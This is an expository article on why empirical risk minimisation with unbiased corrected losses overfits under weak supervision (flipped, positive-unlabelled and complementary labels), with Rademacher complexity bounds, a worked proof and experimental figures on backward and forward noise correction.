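# Why empirical risk minimisation overfits under weak supervision, and what Rademacher generalisation bounds say about it

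## Risk, weak labels and Rademacher complexity

Weakly supervised learning trains classifiers without a correct label for every example. Correct labels can be expensive. An expert radiologist, for example, may need hours to mark up a single scan (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*). Cheaper labels are noisy, partial or indirect, but if we know how they were generated, we can still estimate a given classifier's error rate without bias.

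Overfitting starts when the learner searches a flexible family of models for the one with the lowest estimated error. The estimate often falls below zero, which is impossible for a real error rate, while the real error rises. Sugiyama (2024), in *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision*, shows this pattern in training curves and says the problem is more critical for flexible models such as deep networks. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can match random plus and minus signs, is a standard tool for bounding how far off such estimates can be.

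### Classification, risk and empirical risk minimisation

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns a label to an input $x$. A loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ puts a price on the answer when the true label is $y$. The zero–one loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Finding the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is computationally hard in general, so practitioners usually train with a smoother loss. The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss on fresh, correctly labelled data:

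$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y,f(x))].$$

The learner cannot compute this number because the distribution that produces the data is unknown. The usual solution is to replace the expectation with an average over $n$ training examples, the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$, and pick the classifier in some class $\mathcal F$ with the lowest empirical risk (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

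Suppose a blood test gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and exactly the patients who score above 0.5 are ill. The rule "ill above $t$" has risk $|t-0.5|$, so a threshold of 0.6 misclassifies one patient in ten. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks a threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample, say of a thousand diagnosed patients. Any threshold between the highest healthy score and the lowest ill score makes no mistakes on the sample, and with a thousand patients those two scores are about 0.002 apart. ERM therefore works very well when the labels are correct and the class is this simple.

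### Four kinds of weak label

Now suppose the diagnoses are unreliable or missing. Four cases recur in the literature:

- *Flipped labels.* Each example has a label, but with some probability chance has replaced the true class with another.
- *Positive and unlabelled data.* The learner has some confirmed positives and a pool of examples of unknown class, such as the links a user clicked and all the others.
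- *Two unlabelled pools.* No example has a label, but the pools contain different proportions of positives, and the learner knows both proportions.
- *Complementary labels.* The annotator names a class that the example does not belong to ("not class 1"), which is much quicker than picking the right one from a long list.

Researchers developed these settings separately, each with its own formula for the risk. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) describes fifteen of them in a single framework, in which a matrix mixes the clean distributions into the ones the learner observes.

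### Undoing the corruption on average

The recipe is easiest to follow for labels. Let $T$ be a matrix whose entry $T_{aj}$ is the probability that an example of true class $j$ arrives with observed label $a$. Each column sums to one. At a given input $x$, write $p(x)$ for the vector of joint probabilities of $x$ with each true class and $\tilde p(x)$ for the same vector with observed labels. Then $\tilde p(x)=T\,p(x)$. Write $\ell(x)$ for the vector of losses that the classifier would incur at $x$ under each possible true class. If $T$ has an inverse, inserting $T^{-1}T$ changes nothing:

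$$R(f)=\int \ell(x)^{\top}p(x)\,dx=\int \ell(x)^{\top}T^{-1}\,T\,p(x)\,dx=\int \tilde\ell(x)^{\top}\tilde p(x)\,dx,\qquad \tilde\ell=(T^{-1})^{\top}\ell .$$

The right-hand side involves only observed labels, so averaging the *corrected loss* $\tilde\ell$ over the weakly labelled sample gives an unbiased risk estimator, meaning that for any fixed classifier its average over repeated samples equals the true risk. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, prove this for every corruption that has a left inverse, including cases with more possible observed labels than true ones. The method rewrites the expectation in terms of what the sampling scheme makes observable, without trying to infer any individual's hidden label. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) treats this as the central principle of the field.

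The learner must know $T$, or estimate it beforehand, and $T$ must be invertible. If half of all labels flip at random, the observed label carries no information about the true one, and $T$ is not invertible. The same is true for two unlabelled pools with the same share of positives, because both pools then have the same distribution.

For two classes and a flip probability $\rho$ that is the same for both,

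$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-\rho&\rho\\ \rho&1-\rho\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-2\rho}\begin{pmatrix}1-\rho&-\rho\\ -\rho&1-\rho\end{pmatrix},$$

and the corrected loss for an observed label $y$ is

$$\tilde\ell(y,f(x))=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(y,f(x))-\rho\,\ell(-y,f(x))}{1-2\rho}.$$

Suppose $\rho=0.2$ and the loss is zero–one. A classifier that agrees with the observed label scores $-1/3$, and one that disagrees scores $4/3$. If the classifier is right about a patient, the observed label agrees with it four times in five, so the average score is $0.8\times(-1/3)+0.2\times(4/3)=0$. If the classifier is wrong, the average is $0.8\times(4/3)+0.2\times(-1/3)=1$. These averages equal the true zero–one losses only because the score for agreement is negative.

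When $T$ is invertible, no correction can avoid minus signs unless each class can produce only one observed label. To see why, suppose that $T^{-1}$ has no negative entries and that some class $j$ can produce two different observed labels, $a$ and $b$. Because $TT^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, $\sum_k T_{ak}(T^{-1})_{kc}=0$ for every $c\neq a$. The entries of $T$ are probabilities, so no term in this sum is negative, and every term must be zero. Since $T_{aj}>0$, it follows that $(T^{-1})_{jc}=0$ for every $c\neq a$. The same argument with $b$ gives $(T^{-1})_{jc}=0$ for every $c\neq b$. Row $j$ of $T^{-1}$ would then be all zeros, which is impossible for an invertible matrix. So $T^{-1}$ must have negative entries, and a non-negative loss can become negative after correction.

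Positive-unlabelled data lead to the same result more directly. The unlabelled pool mixes positives and negatives, so to find the average loss on negatives, the learner has to subtract the positives' contribution from the pool's loss.

If some labels are missing at random, at the same rate in both classes, the learner can avoid the minus signs by discarding the unlabelled examples and scaling up the loss on the rest. Chiang and Sugiyama also describe a method that replaces $T^{-1}$ with the probabilities of each true class given the observed label and the input. These weights are never negative, but they depend on the probability of each class at each input, which is roughly what the learner is trying to estimate.

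How far the corrected loss can fall depends on the loss being corrected. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) note that with symmetric flips, the corrected zero–one loss is the ordinary one, shifted and rescaled. ERM therefore picks the same classifier with or without the correction. The logistic loss behaves differently because it has no upper limit. As a model grows more confident in an observed label, its loss on that label tends to zero while its loss on the opposite label grows without bound. The correction subtracts a multiple of the latter, so the corrected loss tends to minus infinity.

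### A fixed classifier and a selected one

Unbiasedness is a property of classifiers that someone chose before looking at the data. For one such classifier, with losses between 0 and 1, the empirical risk is an average of $n$ independent terms, and Hoeffding's inequality puts it within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true risk with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a thousand examples and 95 per cent confidence that is 0.043. Corrected losses spread more widely. In the example above they run from $-1/3$ to $4/3$, a range of $5/3$ in place of 1, and the margin stretches in proportion to 0.072. This ratio is the *amplification factor*. For symmetric flips it equals $1/(1-2\rho)$, so it reaches 5 when 40 per cent of labels flip, and a learner who wants the original margin back needs 25 times as many examples. Weak labels make the estimate for a fixed classifier noisier, then,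 but the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

None of this covers a classifier that the learner selected *because* its estimate was low. Suppose a learner tests a thousand classifiers on the same hundred examples, and each classifier guesses by tossing a coin, so its true risk is 0.5. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, so an individual estimate is quite trustworthy, but the lowest of the thousand will probably be about 0.34 by chance.

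The same thing happens in the blood test example with a flexible class. We flip a fifth of 1,000 diagnoses, keep the correction for $\rho=0.2$, and compare four rules. The fourth rule gives each new patient the observed diagnosis of the training patient with the nearest score, so it reproduces every observed diagnosis in the training set, including the false ones.

| Rule | Estimated risk on the sample | True risk |
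|---|---|---|
| Everyone is ill | about 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ill above 0.6 | about 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ill above 0.5 | about 0 | 0 |
| Copy the nearest training patient | $-0.33$ | about 0.2 |

The estimates are accurate for the three simple rules. The copying rule, however, scores $-1/3$ on every training patient, which is the lowest possible value, so ERM over a class that contains it will choose it over the perfect rule. In use, it misdiagnoses about a fifth of patients because about a fifth of the diagnoses it copies are false.

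The estimate for the perfect rule has a standard deviation of about 0.02 and will fall slightly below zero roughly half the time, so a negative estimate alone doesn't prove there is a problem. But a value of $-0.33$ is about sixteen standard deviations below zero. Selection can explain a value that low, but ordinary sampling error can't.

A guarantee for ERM therefore has to cover every classifier that might have been selected. The relevant quantity is the *uniform deviation*, the largest difference between estimated and true risk over the whole class:

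$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,|\hat R(f)-R(f)|.$$

### Rademacher complexity

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate Rademacher complexity by asking how far a classifier's training error might stray from its true error. They split the sample at random into two halves and compare the classifier's error rates on each. The difference is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i\sigma_i e_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ for examples in one half and $-1$ for those in the other, and $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier errs on example $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a fixed classifier the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but for almost any split, a rich class may contain a classifier that errs on one half and not on the other.

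The definition averages this worst case over random signs. For a class $\mathcal G$ of real-valued functions and a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with each $\sigma_i$ independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\right],$$

and $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$ is its average over samples. If $\mathcal G$ contains the losses of all classifiers in $\mathcal F$, and those losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

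$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The last term is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ error of a single average. The middle term accounts for the extra error that comes from choosing a classifier to fit the sample. The next section gives the proof, with flipped labels. The contraction lemma relates the complexity of the classifiers to that of their losses. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, composing with it multiplies the complexity by at most $L$. A corrected loss is usually steeper than the original, so amplification increases this complexity bound too.

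Two cases mark the ends of the scale.

**Linear functions with bounded norms.** Let the class consist of the functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$, and let every input satisfy $\|x_i\|\le r$. For given signs, the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ and has length $B$, so the supremum equals $\frac Bn\left\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\right\|$. The mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. When one expands the square, the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ average to zero, and only $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le nr^2$ survives. Hence

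$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac Bn\sqrt{nr^2}=\frac{Br}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $B=10$, $r=1$ and ten thousand examples, this is 0.1, and four times the data would halve it. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. Bandeira and colleagues extend the result to kernel methods, whose feature spaces can have infinitely many dimensions.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that learnability depends on how much room the learner has to choose, not on small weights themselves. Replacing the condition $\|w\|\le B$ with $\|w-w_0\|\le B$, for some enormous fixed vector $w_0$, can give every function in the class a huge norm. The complexity doesn't change, because the added term $\langle w_0,\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\rangle$ doesn't depend on the choice of $w$ and averages to zero.

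**All bounded functions.** Now let the class contain every function with values between $-1$ and 1, and let the inputs be distinct. For any choice of signs, some function has $f(x_i)=\sigma_i$ at every training point, so the supremum is 1 however many examples there are. For functions between 0 and 1, the same argument gives $1/2$. The middle term of the bound is then 1, so the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most the estimated risk plus slightly more than 1. With the corrected losses of the blood test, the complexity is half their range, $5/6$, and the copying rule gets a guarantee of $-1/3+5/3=4/3$. This is true but useless, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

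Real models fall somewhere in between. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the class of yes-or-no functions that memorise $k$ points has empirical complexity of at least $k/n$, as long as the sample holds at least $k$ distinct inputs. A model that can memorise a tenth of its training set therefore has a complexity of at least 0.1, and more data won't lower that bound if the number of points the model can memorise grows in proportion to the data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the exact complexity of a large network is intractable to compute in practice, because the supremum is taken over every function the network could compute.

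Rademacher complexity accurately measures the uniform deviation. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) states that it "tightly controls" uniform convergence, with lower bounds of a similar form to the upper ones. A high value for a class of losses therefore means that some classifier in the class has a badly misleading risk estimate. The complexity of the class does not determine whether training ends at that classifier or at a harmless one nearby.

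### Three errors, and what counts as overfitting

Let $\hat f$ be the classifier that training produces. Three quantities describe how it can disappoint.

- The *generalisation gap* is $R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)$, the true risk minus the estimate on the training data.
- The *estimation error* is $R(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)$, the harm done by having a finite sample with which to search the class.
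- The *approximation error* is $\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)-R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest risk of any classifier whatever. It is the harm done by the limits of the class, and no amount of data reduces it.

*Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) calls the sum of the approximation error and the estimation error the excess risk. A larger class lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error.

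Uniform deviation controls the estimation error through a short chain. Let $f^*$ be the best classifier in the class, assuming there is one. Then

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\big[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat R(f^*)-R(f^*)\big].$$

Under ERM the middle bracket is at most zero, and each of the others is at most the uniform deviation. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the uniform deviation. A large uniform deviation does not imply a large estimation error, because ERM can still choose a good classifier from the class.

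The gap and the estimation error can also differ a lot in size. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example with correct labels but overlapping classes, in which every input is positive with probability 0.9. Copying the nearest training label produces no training errors but a risk of about 0.18, however large the sample, so the gap is about 0.18. Always answering "positive" has a risk of 0.10. Among all possible classifiers the approximation error is zero, so the estimation error of the copying rule is about 0.08. In the blood test with flipped labels, the copying rule has an estimation error of about 0.2 and a gap of about 0.53. Most of that gap comes from the estimate being below zero, which has no effect on patients.

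*Overfitting* here therefore means that the learner has moved to a classifier with a lower estimated risk but a higher true risk. A large gap or a negative estimate is not enough. Overfitting can happen during training, when a network's training score keeps improving after its true accuracy has peaked, or when someone enlarges the class, as when the copying rule was added to the thresholds.

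## Binary labels flipped at random

In the blood test example, the diagnoses of ill and healthy patients were flipped at random at the same rate. In practice, the two error rates often differ. A clinic might miss three in ten ill patients but wrongly diagnose only one in ten healthy patients. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived a corrected loss for this case, and a Rademacher bound for the classifier that minimises it, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013).

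### The corrected loss for two flip rates

Let the true label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier output a score $t=f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. Noise flips a positive label with probability $\rho_+$ and a negative label with probability $\rho_-$. The flips depend only on $y$. The learner knows both rates, and $\rho_++\rho_-<1$.

The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ has to average to the ordinary loss whichever class is the true one. That gives two equations in two unknowns:

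$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(+1,t)+\rho_+\,\tilde\ell(-1,t)=\ell(+1,t),$$
$$\rho_-\,\tilde\ell(+1,t)+(1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell(-1,t)=\ell(-1,t).$$

Multiply the first by $1-\rho_-$, the second by $\rho_+$, and subtract. The terms in $\tilde\ell(-1,t)$ cancel, and the factor left in front of $\tilde\ell(+1,t)$ is $(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho_-)-\rho_+\rho_-=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. Hence

$$\tilde\ell(+1,t)=\frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(+1,t)-\rho_+\,\ell(-1,t)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-},\qquad \tilde\ell(-1,t)=\frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell(-1,t)-\rho_-\,\ell(+1,t)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

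To check this for a true positive, write $D=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$ and average over the observed label $\tilde y$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[\tilde\ell(\tilde y,t)\mid y=+1]&=(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(+1,t)+\rho_+\,\tilde\ell(-1,t)\\
&=\tfrac1D\big[(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho_-)\ell(+1,t)-(1-\rho_+)\rho_+\ell(-1,t)\\
&\qquad\;+\rho_+(1-\rho_+)\ell(-1,t)-\rho_+\rho_-\ell(+1,t)\big]\\
&=\tfrac1D\big[(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho_-)-\rho_+\rho_-\big]\ell(+1,t)\\
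&=\ell(+1,t).
\end{aligned}$$

The second and third terms in the bracket cancel, leaving $D\,\ell(+1,t)$. Exchanging plus and minus gives the corresponding result for a true negative. Averaging over inputs and true labels then gives $R(f)$ for any fixed $f$.

In the clinic, $\rho_+=0.3$ and $\rho_-=0.1$, so $D=0.6$. Under the corrected zero–one loss, agreeing with an observed "ill" gives a loss of $-1/2$ and disagreeing gives $3/2$. For an observed "healthy", the losses are $-1/6$ and $7/6$. The average loss for calling an ill patient ill is $0.7\times(-1/2)+0.3\times(7/6)=0$, and for calling a healthy patient ill it is $0.1\times(-1/2)+0.9\times(7/6)=1$. Disagreeing with an observed "ill" gives a larger loss than disagreeing with an observed "healthy" because false alarms are rarer than missed cases.

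Ignoring the flips here causes errors that a larger sample does not remove. A patient who is ill with probability $\eta$ gets the label "ill" with probability $0.1+0.6\eta$, which exceeds one half only when $\eta>2/3$. A learner that ignores the flips will therefore classify a patient with a 60 per cent chance of being ill as healthy. The correction moves the threshold on $\eta$ back to one half.

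Natarajan and colleagues also found a way to move the threshold without negative losses. In the clinic, their weighted loss is 0.6 for disagreeing with an observed "ill", 0.4 for disagreeing with an observed "healthy", and zero for agreeing with either. Multiplying this loss by $10/3$ and subtracting a constant for each observed label ($1/2$ for "ill", $1/6$ for "healthy") gives the corrected zero–one loss exactly. The constants don't depend on the classifier, so ERM chooses the same classifier with either loss. The weighted loss ranks classifiers but doesn't estimate their risk. It also doesn't protect against overfitting, because a classifier that fits every noisy label has a weighted loss of zero, the lowest possible.

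### How much the corrected loss stretches

Suppose labels in both classes flip at the same rate $\rho<1/2$, and the ordinary loss lies between 0 and $M$. The corrected loss is smallest when the loss for the observed label is 0 and the loss for the opposite label is $M$, and largest when these are swapped. It therefore lies between $-\rho M/(1-2\rho)$ and $(1-\rho)M/(1-2\rho)$, an interval of length $M/(1-2\rho)$.

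The slope grows in the same way. If $\ell$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in the score, then for any two scores $s$ and $t$

$$|\tilde\ell(y,t)-\tilde\ell(y,s)|\le\frac{(1-\rho)L|t-s|+\rho L|t-s|}{1-2\rho}=\frac{L}{1-2\rho}\,|t-s| .$$

The minus sign in the corrected loss does not reduce either limit, because the two losses usually move in opposite directions as the score changes. With unequal rates, both limits grow by a factor of $(1+|\rho_+-\rho_-|)/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$, which is 2 for the clinic.

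van Rooyen and Williamson measure the difficulty of a corruption by the largest absolute value of the corrected loss relative to that of the ordinary one. For zero–one loss at $\rho=0.4$, this ratio is 3, while the ranges differ by a factor of 5. The range is the better guide to sampling error, because adding a constant to a loss changes its largest absolute value but not how much its average varies between samples.

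The corrected logistic loss has no lower limit, and a short formula shows how fast it falls. With margin $m=yt$, the ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Its value at $-m$ is its value at $m$ plus $m$, so the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell=\ln(1+e^{-m})-\frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,m .$$

At $\rho=0.4$ the last term is $-2m$, so a model that fits every noisy label with a margin of 10 has an estimated risk of about $-20$. With a margin of 100, the estimated risk is about $-200$.

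The added term is a straight line, so the corrected logistic loss is still convex, and a linear model is easy to train with it. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the correction preserves convexity for any convex loss whose second derivative is the same under both labels, which includes the squared and Huber losses. The hinge loss of support vector machines does not meet this condition, and its corrected version is not convex.

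### A classifier that fits every noisy label

If 40 per cent of labels flip and the loss is zero–one, the estimated loss is $-0.4/0.2=-2$ when the classifier agrees with the observed label and $0.6/0.2=3$ when it disagrees. A classifier that disagrees with a fraction $d$ of the observed labels therefore has an estimated risk of $-2+5d$.

The perfect classifier disagrees with about 40 per cent of the noisy labels, so its estimated risk is about 0, which matches its true risk. A classifier that memorises the noisy labels disagrees with none of them, so its estimated risk is $-2$, even though it is wrong on the roughly 40 per cent of training points whose labels flipped. ERM therefore selects the memorising classifier over the perfect one. Their estimated risks differ by about 2, although true risk can be at most 1.

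ERM would also pick the memorising classifier from the raw labels, but the correction makes the gap larger. Suppose the memorising classifier is also wrong on 40 per cent of new patients. It then disagrees with $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=48$ per cent of new noisy labels, so its gap on raw labels is 0.48. On the corrected scale, the gap is $0.4-(-2)=2.4$, five times as large.

### Proof of the Rademacher bound

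Let $\tilde L$ be the largest slope of the corrected loss and $\tilde M$ the length of the interval that contains its values. Let $\hat R(f)$ be the average corrected loss on $n$ independent noisy examples $z_i=(x_i,\tilde y_i)$, let $\hat f$ minimise it over the class $\mathcal F$, and let $f^*$ have the lowest true risk in $\mathcal F$. The claim is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\;\le\;4\tilde L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+2\tilde M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

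Let $\Phi=\sup_{f}\,[R(f)-\hat R(f)]$ be the largest amount by which $\hat R$ underestimates the risk of any classifier in the class. The proof shows that $\Phi$ stays close to its average and then bounds that average. The last step concerns the classifier that ERM picks.

**Bounded differences.** Replacing one training example changes $\hat R(f)$ by at most $\tilde M/n$, for every $f$ at once, so it changes the supremum by at most $\tilde M/n$ too. McDiarmid's inequality turns this stability into a probability. Reveal the examples one at a time and follow the expected value of $\Phi$ given those seen so far. Each new example moves this value by an amount that averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most $\tilde M/n$. Hoeffding's lemma states that a variable $X$ with mean zero in an interval of length $c$ satisfies $\mathbb E\,e^{sX}\le e^{s^2c^2/8}$ for every $s$. Over $n$ steps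 the exponents add up to $s^2\tilde M^2/8n$, and Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\Phi-\mathbb E\Phi\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-s\varepsilon+s^2\tilde M^2/8n}.$$

The best choice is $s=4n\varepsilon/\tilde M^2$, which makes the right-hand side $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\tilde M^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta/2$ and solving for $\varepsilon$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

$$\Phi\le\mathbb E\Phi+\tilde M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

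**Symmetrisation.** Imagine a second noisy sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$, independent of the first. Because the corrected loss is unbiased, $R(f)$ is the expected value of the estimate on this second sample. This is the only place where the proof uses unbiasedness. Write $g_f(z)$ for the corrected loss of $f$ on $z$. Taking the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

$$\mathbb E\Phi\le\mathbb E\,\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[g_f(z_i')-g_f(z_i)\big].$$

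The two examples in each pair come from the same distribution. Swapping them changes nothing on average but reverses the sign of the $i$-th term. One can therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$ and leave the expectation as it was. Splitting the supremum of the sum into a sum of two suprema gives

$$\mathbb E\Phi\le\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,g_f(z_i')+\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i(-\sigma_i)\,g_f(z_i)=2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G),$$

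where $\mathcal G$ is the class of functions $g_f$. In the last step, $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$.

**Contraction.** It remains to replace the complexity of the losses with that of the classifiers. Write $\varphi_i(t)=\tilde\ell(\tilde y_i,t)$. Fix every sign except the first, and let $u(f)=\sum_{i\ge2}\sigma_i\varphi_i(f(x_i))$. Averaging over $\sigma_1=\pm1$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
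&\tfrac12\sup_f\big[u(f)+\varphi_1(f(x_1))\big]+\tfrac12\sup_{h}\big[u(h)-\varphi_1(h(x_1))\big]\\
&\quad\le\tfrac12\sup_{f,h}\big[u(f)+u(h)+\tilde L\,|f(x_1)-h(x_1)|\big]\\
&\quad=\tfrac12\sup_{f,h}\big[u(f)+u(h)+\tilde L\,(f(x_1)-h(x_1))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality uses only the fact that $\varphi_1$ is $\tilde L$-Lipschitz. We can drop the absolute value because $u(f)+u(h)$ is symmetric in $f$ and $h$, so we can swap them if the difference is negative. The last line is the average of $\sup_f[u(f)+\tilde L\sigma_1f(x_1)]$ over $\sigma_1$. This step therefore replaces $\varphi_1(f(x_1))$ with $\tilde L f(x_1)$. Repeating it for each remaining example gives $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\le\tilde L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$.

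**The classifier that ERM picks.** So far, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

$$\sup_f\,[R(f)-\hat R(f)]\le2\tilde L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\tilde M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The same argument with the signs reversed bounds $\sup_f[\hat R(f)-R(f)]$, and both bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The uniform deviation is then at most the right-hand side above. The estimation error of ERM is at most twice the uniform deviation, because we apply the deviation bound once to $\hat f$ and once to $f^*$, which proves the claim.

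The doubling makes the bound slightly looser than necessary. Because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound the error in its estimated risk. The 4 could therefore be a 2, though the usual statement keeps it.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, verified symmetrisation, the bounded-differences step and McDiarmid's inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. Their version assumes losses between $-b$ and $b$, so $2b$ replaces $\tilde M$. Natarajan and colleagues omit the range from the last term, writing it as $2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, and the longer *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) repeats this form. It is too small when the corrected loss has a range above 1, as it usually does once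 labels flip.

### Numbers for a linear class

Take linear functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ where the limits on the lengths of $w$ and $x$ multiply to 1, so that $\mathfrak R_n\le1/\sqrt n$. The ramp loss is $(1-yt)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. It has slope $1/2$ and range 1, and its values under the two labels add up to 1, so the correction multiplies both slope and range by exactly $1/(1-2\rho)$. With $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and clean labels, the bound is

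$$4\times\tfrac12\times0.01+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}}\approx0.020+0.027=0.047 .$$

At $\rho=0.4$ both terms are five times as large, and the bound is 0.236. Both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes 250,000 noisy labels to bring the bound back to 0.047.

| Flip rate | Amplification factor | Bound with 10,000 labels | Labels needed for 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | 10,000 |
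| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.059 | 15,625 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.079 | about 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.118 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.236 | 250,000 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.472 | 1,000,000 |

A classifier that always outputs a score of 0 has a ramp risk of 0.5, so a bound of 0.236 is still informative, but one of 0.472 is almost uninformative.

van Rooyen and Williamson draw a purchasing rule from bounds of this kind: buy the labels for which the price times the squared size of the corrected loss is lowest. If range measures size, a label with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong is worth buying only if it costs less than a twenty-fifth of a clean one. The rule rests on an upper bound, and whether every method must pay the full factor is a separate question.

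Even with the corrected loss, accuracy on small datasets can fall sharply as more labels are flipped. Natarajan and colleagues trained kernel classifiers with the corrected logistic loss on six standard datasets. On 270 heart-disease records, accuracy fell from 83.0 per cent with a fifth of the labels flipped to 57.0 per cent with two fifths flipped. Always predicting the more common class would score about 56 per cent. On 768 diabetes records, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 65.9 per cent, and the more common class makes up 65 per cent of the data. The drop was smaller on thyroid data, from 87.8 to 83.1 per cent. The bound guarantees little for the heart data, because the range term alone would be 0.83 at a flip rate of 0.4 even if all 270 records had been used for training. On two-dimensional data that a straight line separates, the same method reached 98.5 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent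 of labels flipped.

In those experiments, the rates in the formula were chosen by cross-validation rather than set to their true values. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) goes further and treats the rates as parameters to optimise, with the unbiased choice as one setting among many. This can make sense in a small sample, because a lower assumed rate amplifies the loss less, though it adds some bias.

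### Backward and forward correction in deep networks

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, brought the corrected loss to deep networks with many classes. They called it *backward* correction, because multiplying the losses by the inverse of $T$ undoes the noise. They set it against a *forward* correction that leaves the labels alone and adds the noise to the predictions. The network outputs a vector $\hat p(x)$ of probabilities for the true classes, $T\hat p(x)$ gives the matching probabilities for the observed labels, and the loss is

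$$-\ln\big[T\hat p(x)\big]_{\tilde y}.$$

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network minimises the forward-corrected loss when $T\hat p(x)$ equals the true distribution of observed labels at $x$. If $T$ is invertible, $\hat p(x)$ then equals the true class probabilities. The loss therefore has the right minimiser, although its value doesn't estimate the clean risk. It is never negative, and computing it doesn't require inverting $T$.

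The experiments used standard image datasets with flipped labels: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). "Similar classes" below means flips such as truck to automobile or cat to dog. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, with $T$ known exactly.

| Data and flips | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no flips | 90.1 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
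| CIFAR-10, 20% to any class | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to similar classes | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% to similar classes | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% to similar classes | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% to similar classes | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |
| MNIST, 60% to similar classes | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 |

The rows with 60 per cent flips mostly show the bias from ignoring $T$. In CIFAR-10, the flips make most labels wrong in five of the ten classes. A network that learned the noisy labels perfectly would misclassify all five and score about 50 per cent, close to the 53.6 in the table. Both corrections remove this bias and greatly improve accuracy.

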